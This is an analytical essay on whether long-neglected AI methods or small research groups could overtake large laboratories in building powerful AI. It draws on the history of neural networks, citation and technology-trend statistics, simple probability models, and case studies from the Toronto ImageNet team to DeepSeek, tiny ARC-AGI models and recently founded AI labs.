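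The 2008 post also stresses how slowly backpropagation arrived. Werbos's thesis of 1974 came seventeen years after Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957, and Yudkowsky wrote that without knowing the history he would have guessed a gap of between five minutes and three days. He knew that a simple idea could go unnoticed for years, and he refused to treat past failure as proof of future failure. He therefore held most of the premises of the argument from neglect, but they did not lead him to the right method.

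People who extrapolated from computing power did better. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that progress in AI depended mainly on the computing power available to researchers. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by about 2010 and machines to match people by about 2028. The second date has not yet come, but it looks far more sensible now than most forecasts of its time. But he based it on trends in computing, not on backpropagation or any other particular way of training networks.

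Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came closer to predicting both the method and the date. He expected neural networks to take off and reach human level in the mid-2020s. His two reasons were the growth of computing power and a run of discoveries in neuroscience. The neuroscience seems to have mattered much less, since the designs that succeeded draw little on it.

DARPA had an early version of the same bet. In 1988 its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, explained that small networks did badly on small problems, but the programme's supporters at the agency believed large networks would do well on large ones. He called this a gamble, because no theory was good enough to support it. Similar reasoning later led to LLMs. But DARPA wanted experimental evidence, and the computers of 1988 could not run networks nearly large enough to provide it.

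Many people also predicted success too early. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected to finish, within about a year, a perceptron that could recognise its surroundings without human training. Minsky (1991), in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, mentions researchers who hoped that neural networks would "quickly overtake" symbolic systems. That took about another twenty years. Someone who had backed neural networks whenever an enthusiast predicted imminent success would have been wrong in 1958 and again around 1990. The few people who were right about the 2010s deserve some credit for their reasoning, but they are easier to identify now than they would have been then.

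### Waiting for hardware

Minsky himself had abandoned neural networks partly for lack of hardware. In 1951 he had built a machine with 40 artificial neurons that learned to find its way through a maze. He later considered building a much larger random network, which might by luck learn to imagine things. Liu quotes his conclusion that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he could not afford. Nobody could tell which without building a bigger machine, because a small one would give disappointing results either way.

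Rosenblatt's equipment shows how far away such a machine was. His perceptron had 400 light sensors and stored each adjustable weight in a variable resistor, which an electric motor turned as the machine learned. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 had tens of millions of weights. In his last years Rosenblatt was working on a much larger perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say aloud that it must be a mouse.

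Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought more money would not have helped, since a large machine would have been pointless before engineers could pack huge numbers of components onto a chip. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that hardware would have kept neural networks from succeeding twenty years earlier. Ordinary computers saved money by sending every calculation through one small, heavily reused piece of silicon. Neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications, and special boards that did many at once would have been very expensive.

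Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this pattern in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks needed a chip that could do many simple calculations in parallel. The Toronto team ran its network across two graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers had developed mainly for video games.

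Hardware was not all that was missing, though. Backpropagation works only if a slight change to a weight also changes the final error slightly. The units of Rosenblatt's day switched abruptly from off to on, so a small nudge to a weight usually changed nothing, and it was impossible to tell which way to move it. Rumelhart, Hinton and their colleague Ronald Williams used a smooth S-shaped response instead:

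output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k* × total input))

Here *k* is a positive constant that sets how steep the curve is. The curve's slope is *k* × output × (1 − output), which is greatest when the output is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the output nears 0 or 1. The training procedure therefore changes units most when their output is near 0.5 and very little when it is near 0 or 1. This idea could not have come from faster computers, and researchers could have found it much sooner. LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States also developed similar methods independently in the mid-1980s, which suggests that the idea was not very hard to find once enough people were looking.

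The early neglect therefore probably delayed the field by some years. If people had listened to Werbos in 1974, the revival of 1986 might have come sooner. It is much less likely that the success on ImageNet would also have come sooner. The networks of the 1980s could do useful things, such as turning written text into speech with about 18,000 connections, but researchers then had no cheap GPUs and no collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on.

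Norvig's experience in the early 1980s suggests roughly how long a judgement based on hardware stays valid. He and his fellow students gave up on a network after a two-day run. If computing power doubled every two years, the same run would have taken under three minutes twenty years later. The network might have needed much longer than two days, so this doesn't prove that it would have worked. But the experiment would have been easy to repeat in 2001, and the original reason for giving up would no longer have applied. When Koller made her remark about handwriting, researchers were still rejecting neural networks, now because they considered them ad hoc.

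The experts were right that neural networks could not do much with the computers and data of the 1960s, and mostly right that they could not handle large problems in the 1990s. But they let their opinion of the results become an opinion of the method, and they held it after the conditions that had justified it were gone. The lesson is to recheck dismissed methods as conditions change, starting with those that failed because they needed more computing power or data than anyone had.

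This is narrower than the claim that expert neglect is weak evidence. An expert's judgement that a method does not work may be strong evidence in the year it is made and almost no evidence once computers are a thousand times faster. It also lets observers track the price of computing, which is public. But it helps less with the kind of method Byrnes expects, since nobody can rerun an algorithm that hasn't been invented yet.

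Rechecking also requires people who still know how to make the method work. Hinton, one of the winners of 2012, had worked on neural networks since before the revival of the 1980s, and his students benefited from that experience. If only five laboratories could train deep networks in the 2000s, most people with fast enough computers could have tried to train one, failed, and concluded that the old verdict was correct.

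## How often neglected approaches succeed

People remember the long neglect of neural networks because they later succeeded. Other methods lost their funding in the same years and never recovered, and few people can name them now. This is a selection effect, a distortion from counting only some of the cases, here the successes.

The estimated success rate of neglected approaches depends heavily on how many failures are counted, which a vivid success like neural networks doesn't reveal. Neural networks took 54 years to succeed, from the perceptron of 1958 to the ImageNet result of 2012. Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by typing it in, has gone 40 years without succeeding. Together they give one success in 94 years, or about 1% a year. Including eight more methods that each went 40 years without success would lower the rate to one success in 414 years, or about 0.24% a year.

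The winning method's past unpopularity is also unsurprising. Almost any method that researchers pursue for half a century will fall out of favor for a decade or two, whether or not experts are good at spotting failures.

There is no agreed list of research approaches to count. The nearest substitutes are scientific papers, of which there are millions, and measured trends in technology.

### Papers that took off late

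Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then becomes widely cited. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, spanning more than a century. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far it fell below the line in between:

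score = sum, over all years up to the best one, of (line − citations that year) ÷ (citations that year, or 1 if there were none)

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, while one that nobody cites for twenty years and that then gets 50 citations in one year scores 475. That would put it in the top 1,000 of the 22.4 million papers, which takes a score of about 318. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way to simplify large data sets.

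Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is not exceptional, meaning that scores run continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap separating a few outliers. This does not mean that an ignored paper has good prospects, since the vast majority of papers score low. They also left out papers that had never been cited, which made up 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database, according to their supplement. Some of those were too new to have been noticed. Filippo Radicchi, a co-author, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a ten-year-old paper with no citations to remain uncited forever.

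Anthony van Raan of Leiden University has also counted the failures. He treats a paper as ignored if other people cite it at most once a year on average, and as a late success if it then averages at least five citations a year. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, required ten years of neglect followed by ten years of success. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, required five years of each.

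| Field | Years ignored | Ignored papers | Late successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 4.29 million | 5,247 | 1 in 820 |
| Physics | 10 | 1.04 million | 389 | 1 in 2,660 |
| Engineering and computer science | 10 | 1.16 million | 367 | 1 in 3,150 |
| Chemistry | 10 | 1.17 million | 265 | 1 in 4,410 |

Five citations a year is a modest success. None of the million ignored physics papers averaged 50 citations a year over the following decade. Success was also rarer after longer neglect. In the most recent medical data, about eight times as many papers took off after five years of neglect as after ten.

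The medical figures allow a rough estimate of the Bayes' rule ratio for neglect, which is the share of future successes that were neglected early divided by the share of future failures that were. About 63% of medical papers from 1980 to 2007 were ignored for their first five years. Of the roughly 290,000 published in 2000, 343 took off after five ignored years, and 57% of those, or about 196, ended up among the most cited tenth of that year's papers. They made up about 0.7% of the 29,000 papers in that tenth. About 70% of the other papers were ignored at first. The ratio is therefore about 0.01, so learning that a paper was ignored for its first five years lowers its odds of reaching the top tenth about a hundredfold.

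This overstates the case against neglected papers, because early citations count towards the total and lead to more citations later. A few ignored papers may also have reached the top tenth too slowly to meet van Raan and Winnink's definition. But the ratio would have to be many times larger for neglect to be only weak evidence against a paper.

A neglected research approach should have better odds than an ignored paper. Most ignored papers are minor work that even their authors have moved on from, whereas an approach that keeps its backers for decades has at least persuaded some capable people. An unpopular approach may also have well-cited papers, as neural networks did between 1995 and 2010, so it would not qualify as ignored by these measures. So 1 in 3,000 is probably far too low for an approach with serious supporters, though the counts are not evidence that most such approaches succeed.

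Ke and colleagues also found that about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. These papers succeeded late, when people in another field found a use for them. Neural networks likewise depended on a chip that engineers had developed for video games.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the strength of chess programs. They extended each trend's past record as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured how many years of ordinary progress each new record represented. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five others that clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years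 ahead of the best guess, but the earlier records were too patchy or erratic for the gap to mean much.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. If the earlier trend was exponential, that jump equaled more than 5,000 years of progress.

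Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, clear jump. Grace warns that this is only an upper limit for technology in general, because the group picked trends that people had suggested were likely to contain jumps. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large jump per year, or 2% over twenty years. She still came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well a technology did its whole job. The sixteen product features averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Four of the ten largest jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a new kind of vehicle or signal can't set a record until its range is long enough, and is then immediately faster than every ship. Powerful AI could have a similar threshold, as Byrnes expects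 of brain-like systems. If AI progress is more like a measure of overall performance, these trends suggest that jumps are less likely.

But a jump need not come from a neglected approach. The ten events include a pyramid, a giant steamship, the George Washington Bridge, a long-range German gun and the first intercontinental missile, and most were expensive projects with powerful patrons. Three come closer to the neural network story. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and a second working cable took another eight years, mostly for lack of support. The persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought it forward by years.

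The third is a superconductor, a material that loses all electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 two researchers at IBM found that a ceramic, an unlikely material, superconducted at around that limit, and a related material passed 90 degrees the following year. The experts had a respected theory and were wrong, and further discoveries came within months.

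The comeback of neural networks is not among the jumps. AI Impacts found that the winning ImageNet entry of 2012 was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and that computer chess progressed so smoothly that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. A neglected method can therefore succeed without a large jump in performance. Grace lists it as an open question whether jumps are rarer where people try harder to make progress, so the study does not settle the argument about crowded fields.

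### AI approaches that have not come back

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, began building Cyc. He thought that programs failed because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people don't write down, so his staff encoded it as logical rules. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes an essay by Liu, Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough of these rules it would start to learn by itself, by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

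In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. The project took roughly the amount of work Lenat had estimated and produced far more rules than he had thought necessary, but the promised learning never began. According to Liu, the secrecy of Lenat's company also left outsiders with no evidence that the system was generally intelligent.

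Cyc failed at the goal Lenat set for it, but it still had some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. The system was meant to explain each choice.

Genetic algorithms looked as promising as neural networks to many people in the 1990s. Engineers still use them for problems such as antenna design, but none of today's leading AI systems developed from them. They have revived a little in combination with neural networks. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has an LLM propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best.

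The attempt to copy the cortex's learning algorithm also counts as a failure so far, though Byrnes expects it to succeed eventually.

The same count of failures in 1985, or even in 2005, would have included neural networks. "Failure" can only mean that an approach had not reached a stated goal by a stated date. Statisticians call such records censored, because observation stops before the outcome is known. Treating every unfinished approach as a permanent failure understates the success rate, while leaving unfinished approaches out greatly overstates it, since only successes are ever finished. Counting successes per year of trying, as with Cyc and the perceptron above, avoids both mistakes.

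Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argues that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done", though he doubts that anyone will use Lenat's Cyc as it stands. If someone succeeds with a different method, Lenat will have been right about the problem but wrong about the solution, and it would be too generous to count the case as a neglected approach that succeeded.

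### Inventions that could have come earlier

Byrnes's four examples of breakthroughs that might have come many years earlier differ a good deal in how much they help him.

The "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 puts the thickest part of the bat closer to the player's hands, where many players hit the ball. Wheeled suitcases became common only in the late twentieth century, thousands of years after the wheel. Both show that people can overlook a simple idea, but neither offered rewards close to those of powerful AI.

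Bitcoin, launched in 2009, is a better example. Most of the cryptography it needed had existed for about a decade, its inventor was unknown, and it became enormously valuable. But beforehand, hardly anyone expected a digital currency without a bank to be worth much, so large companies had little reason to search for one. AGI is different because companies already expect it to be worth a great deal.

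Nuclear chain reactions had the largest consequences, but they probably could not have come much earlier, because they depended on advances in nuclear physics. Byrnes raises this objection himself in a note to *Foom & Doom 1*. He replies that one could ask why the physics and the reactor together did not come sooner, and that some missing piece of understanding may be holding up the next kind of AI in the same way. That is possible, but the example would then show people exploiting a discovery within a few years of making it. It would give no reason to think that today's researchers are overlooking something already within reach.

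He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where he says confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. This is closer to his "simple(ish) core of intelligence" than a suitcase is, because specialists were working on the problem and still missed the answer. Few of them stood to get rich from it, though, so the example does not weaken his concession that such breakthroughs are rare where potential profits are extreme.

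All these examples are also subject to the selection effect. The wheeled suitcase is well known, but nobody records the unsuccessful searches for equally simple ideas in other products. The examples show that overlooked inventions exist, but not how often a search finds one.

### Thirty approaches at 2% each

A low success rate for each approach can still add up to a high chance that one of them succeeds. Suppose that there are 30 neglected approaches to AI, that each has a 2% chance of producing powerful AI over some period, and that their fates are independent. All 30 fail with probability 0.98^30, or about 55%, so

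chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

Any approach named in advance still has a 2% chance of success. Both inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. Changing either one changes the result a great deal.

| Chance for each approach | 10 approaches | 30 approaches | 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
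| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

Splitting one approach into ten variants can inflate the total, but it doesn't create ten separate chances of success, because the variants will mostly succeed or fail together.

The weakest assumption is that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Even truly different approaches may all need cheaper computing, better data about the physical world, or an insight into learning that nobody has had. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a shared obstacle blocks all 30 approaches, and that each has a 4% chance of succeeding if it does not. Each approach still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^30), or about 35%. If the obstacle is 80% likely and each approach has a 10% chance without it, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 19%. If all 30 succeed or fail together, it is 2%.

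Shared obstacles also make successes cluster. In the 80% example, if any one approach succeeded, the obstacle would have to be gone, and the chance of success for each of the others would rise from 2% to 10%. The comeback of neural networks may likewise be evidence that other methods that needed the same cheap parallel chips will succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about methods held back by something else.

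The same sort of model can show how much past success should change the estimates of someone who starts out unsure. Suppose every approach has the same chance of success, either 0.5% or 3.5%, and both figures seem equally likely. A named approach then has a 2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 30 independent approaches succeeds is about 40%. If this person learns that at least one of 30 comparable approaches succeeded in the past, which was 66% likely under the higher figure and 14% likely under the lower, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 82%. The chance that at least one of the next 30 succeeds rises from 40% to 57%, and the chance for a named approach rises from 2% to 3%.

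So the precedent can give real support to the weak claim but almost none to a bet on one particular method. The example also depends heavily on knowing that there were 30 past approaches rather than 300, and the selection effect hides that number. Putting a particular method's chance of success well above 3% requires evidence about that method, such as the handwriting results that neural networks already had by 2003. For the brain-like method, Byrnes has to rely on his argument from the cortex.

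## Whether small groups can still pass the large laboratories

A neglected method can succeed without keeping its inventors ahead for long, because larger organisations can copy the idea, hire the people or buy the company. The claim that small groups can pass large laboratories therefore needs separate evidence, and four well-known cases since 2012 provide some. The relevant questions for each case are how small the group was, how new its method was, how long its lead lasted and who profited.

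### Three people and an auction

The Toronto group that won ImageNet in 2012 was just Hinton and two of his students. They used convolutional networks and backpropagation, which dated from the 1980s, but trained a much larger network on two GPUs, with some tricks that made training faster and more reliable. Their lead lasted a year. A different team won in 2013, also with a deep network, and Google won in 2014.

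By then the three no longer worked for themselves. Hinton had realised that Baidu, the Chinese search company, and its rivals would pay far more for a company than for a few hires from a university, so he founded one, DNNresearch. Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind* describes the secret auction that followed in a hotel at Lake Tahoe, when the company was a month old and had three staff and no product. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London startup. Bidding started at $12 million and rose by at least $1 million at a time. According to Technology Times, each bidder had an hour to answer the last offer. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out, while Microsoft withdrew and later rejoined. Hinton sold to Google when the price reached $44 million.

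Google then bought DeepMind, one of the losing bidders. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) gave the reported price as more than $400 million and treated this as the going rate for about a dozen deep-learning researchers, or over $30 million each. The three Toronto researchers had cost about $15 million each a little over a year earlier. They made money from their discovery, but most of the later profit went to companies with the data and computers to use it.

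### OpenAI and scale

Sutskever, one of the two students, left Google in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the idea that models would improve enormously if developers kept giving them more weights, data and compute. The transformer came from Google, and OpenAI added a willingness to spend on making it bigger when many researchers doubted that size would achieve much.

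OpenAI's 2018 paper on the first GPT model had four authors, and its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied the computers. This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a billion dollars going where nobody else has yet put a hundred million, and it took far more hardware than Byrnes's ten chips.

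Of the four cases, OpenAI's comes closest to leapfrogging. OpenAI passed Google, which had invented the method it used, and was still among the leaders in 2026. It stayed independent and took much of the profit, although Microsoft took a large share. Google published a larger model, PaLM, a little under two years after GPT-3, and had chatbots of its own before ChatGPT. But it was slow to release one, and took about four months to answer ChatGPT with a public product. OpenAI succeeded partly because of this hesitation, and incumbents that remember it may not hesitate again.

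### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had perhaps 200 staff when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 reasons in written steps before it answers, and it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. On 27 January, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors were reacting largely to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on.

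DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million in its technical report by pricing the chip-hours of V3's final training run at an assumed rent of $2 each. The run used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the design, the algorithms and the data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent over a billion dollars on servers. Some people compared the $5.6 million with the whole budget of an American laboratory, although it covered only one training run.

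DeepSeek worked within the current approach. Its engineers made better use of restricted chips and worked out for themselves how to train a model to reason, after OpenAI had shown that it was possible. Amodei, who runs a competitor, argued at the time that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that costs had been falling at about this pace anyway. Even on a more generous reading, DeepSeek caught up with the leaders but did not pass them. It led for a time on price and on openness, publishing its weights for anyone to use. Users benefited, and so did the larger laboratories, which could apply the same efficiency gains to many more chips.

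The most useful figure here is the four months between o1 and R1, which was all a competent team needed to reproduce an important advance whose details OpenAI had kept secret. If a small group took the lead with a method that larger laboratories could recognise, it should expect them to reproduce it about as quickly.

### Tiny models on ARC-AGI

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and its developers claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. In this test the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The developers credited the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one fills in the details. Posts about the model drew more than 4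 million views on X.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on puzzles that it keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which is impressive for such a small model. The model scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation does not consider meaningful progress. The foundation's researchers then changed one part at a time to see what produced the score.

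- They swapped the brain-inspired part for an ordinary transformer of the same size, which came within about 5 points.
- They varied a loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt. One round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- They left out 560 of the 960 training puzzles and kept only the worked examples from the 400 puzzles in the public test. The score on that test fell only from 41% to 31%.

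The part that made HRM famous contributed very little to its performance. The loop contributed much more, and it resembles an older design, the Universal Transformer. The model had also learned mostly how to solve particular puzzles. It identifies each puzzle by a number and, as *ARC-AGI and Small Models* points out, can work only on puzzles it has seen in training, so it must be retrained before it can attempt a new one.

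The Tiny Recursive Model followed that autumn. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, its sole author, dropped the two modules, kept the loop and reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million weights. ARC Prize gave her first prize for papers in its 2025 contest. A team of Nvidia employees achieved the contest's best score on ARC-AGI-2, 24.0% at $0.20 per puzzle. They relied mainly on a small language model but also used a version of hers, so an incumbent's staff had adopted her idea within weeks.

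Large models have since scored far higher than both on the easier test, ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. HRM had cost $1.48 per puzzle, but that figure includes training and Google's does not, so the small models' total cost still looks remarkably low. But they never led the field, even in 2025. They are evidence that a clever loop can save a lot of compute on a narrow task, but only weak evidence that a brain-like design can replace an LLM.

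### Laboratories founded since 2024

Since 2024, well-known researchers have left the large laboratories to found their own, which the press calls "neolabs". Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a product on sale, and only slightly more than half had published any code. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with an interest in the trend, counts more than 40 over three years, with $40 billion. Some neolabs work on LLMs, while others were founded to replace LLMs or at least to do something they don't.

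LeCun's AMI Labs builds world models using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). While an LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text, a JEPA system turns what it observes into a compact internal description and learns to predict the description of what comes next. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could forecast, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026 in which he presented JEPA as a more complete route to machines that understand the world. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May offered proofs in support of what JEPA systems aim to learn, but also showed that current models are still brittle. According to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz,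 a co-founder told TechCrunch that the company was still researching and building, and had no product plan or timetable.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 and says it will release nothing until it has a safe superintelligence. He was behind OpenAI's bet on scale but now thinks the returns from scale are shrinking. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reports that he sees poor generalisation as the basic weakness of LLMs, which excel at tasks they have trained on but fail when the setting changes, and that he leans towards a learning mechanism more like the brain's. This sounds close to what Byrnes expects, but SSI has not disclosed its design. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated a rumour that a launch was near. No launch had been reported by early October, and the headline's "language model" seems inconsistent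 with reports that SSI wants to move away from such models.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) writes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Four of the six senior people it announced in September came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at StarCraft II. Since Byrnes uses AlphaZero as his model for how a brain-like system would learn, Ineffable may be the closest public test of his idea. The main difference is that Byrnes expects the work to need hardly any money.

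Two other young companies attracted a buyer or a large investment after a first success. World Labs, founded in April 2024 by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose group created ImageNet, makes models that turn pictures and video into three-dimensional scenes. InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026) reports that the chip company AMD has agreed to buy it and that Li will become AMD's chief scientist. TypeSafe AI makes Jev, a transformer model that produces probabilities for other software to act on and writes no text. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) reports that TypeSafe closed a large funding round 24 days after Jev's launch. TypeSafe says a third of the Fortune 500 already use Jev but does not name them.

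| Laboratory | Money | Shown by early October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion raised | Preprints, no product | Tech Times |
| SSI | $7–8 billion raised | No model or product | Globes, Singh |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion raised, at a value of $5 billion | No model or product in the September coverage | Kahn |
| World Labs | Sale agreed for $8.2 billion in AMD shares | Marble, which generates scenes a user can explore | InfoCity, Okaz |
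| TypeSafe AI | $870 million round, at a value of $7.5 billion | Jev, on sale since 15 September | Infobae |

None of the three laboratories with the most ambitious aims (AMI Labs, SSI and Ineffable) has published a result that threatens the incumbents. This is weak evidence against the three laboratories, since the oldest was only two years old. Byrnes would add that the kind of method he expects should look unimpressive at this stage.

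### Whether a billion dollars is small

SSI is small, with a little over 50 staff according to Globes, but it has raised roughly $150 million for each of them. The total is about 1% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, but far more than the Toronto team or the Tiny Recursive Model project had.

Whether SSI counts as a small group depends on why size matters. People who fear that a few individuals could end up controlling powerful AI should count it as small, because it has fifty people under one founder. People who fear complete surprise have less reason to, since journalists follow these companies closely, even if they can't see the research. The fear that almost anyone could build powerful AI does not apply to a project that needs a billion dollars.

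The new laboratories do change one earlier argument. Greenblatt's estimate for the first brain-like systems, a thousand human lifetimes of compute or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seemed to put them out of reach of everyone except the incumbents. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 per lifetime, such a run would cost

1,000 × $200,000 = $200 million

AMI Labs could pay for that five times over, and SSI about forty times. So even if Greenblatt is right about compute, a company with fifty employees could afford to train the first powerful version, provided it could get the chips.

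A small group would probably have to get its chips from a much larger company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable rents its computing from Google, which also owns DeepMind. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until July 2026, when Nvidia invested $5 billion in it. Dina (2026) writes in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects the investment to give it ten times as much compute within twelve months. Nvidia also got a rare look at SSI's secret research. The large companies that sell computing are therefore likely to learn of a breakthrough before any government does, and they can cut off or outbid a customer.

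The deal is weak evidence that Sutskever's work is making progress, though Xataka infers that Nvidia would not otherwise have risked so much. Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use, so it may well recover some of the money, and it made a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab, another neolab. Sutskever's comment is more informative. He said that SSI has research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer will let it do so. If his method is anything like Byrnes's, the need for such a computer counts against Byrnes's estimate of a few chips and a couple of weeks. Byrnes could answer that SSI has the wrong method.

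### What the incumbents can do

Owning compute matters most once somebody has shown that an idea works. Who wins the race then depends far more on how much compute the method needs than on who starts first. Suppose a small laboratory has 10,000 chips, an incumbent has 100,000, and each chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the incumbent about 35 days and the small laboratory almost a year, so the incumbent could finish first even if it learned of the method six months late. If the run needed only 2 × 10²² FLOP, the small laboratory could finish it in about half an hour, and the incumbent's extra chips would save almost no time.

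Large laboratories can also hire the people who know the method. Low (2026) describes offers of more than $300 million to individual researchers. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two to OpenAI the following January. Refusing to sell a company does not always prevent such losses. When Sutskever refused to sell SSI to Meta in 2025, Meta hired his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

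Researchers also leave the large laboratories to start or join new companies. Kahn places Ineffable's hires in a wave of departures that has led people to think DeepMind is struggling. LeCun came from Meta, Sutskever from OpenAI and Silver from DeepMind. This supports Yudkowsky's version of leapfrogging over Byrnes's. The people most likely to pass the incumbents with a new method are those who learned to train large networks inside them and whose reputations let them raise a billion dollars.

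Large laboratories may not want to use an idea they could copy. Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* argues that they are unlikely to pursue diffusion language models, which start from a rough version of a whole passage and refine it, because models that write one piece after another are improving so well. Google showed an experimental diffusion model in 2025, which fits Alexander's claim that laboratories keep alternatives in reserve and would switch if LLMs stalled. But an experimental model is less than a full research programme, and Google took years to turn the transformer, which its own staff had invented, into a product.

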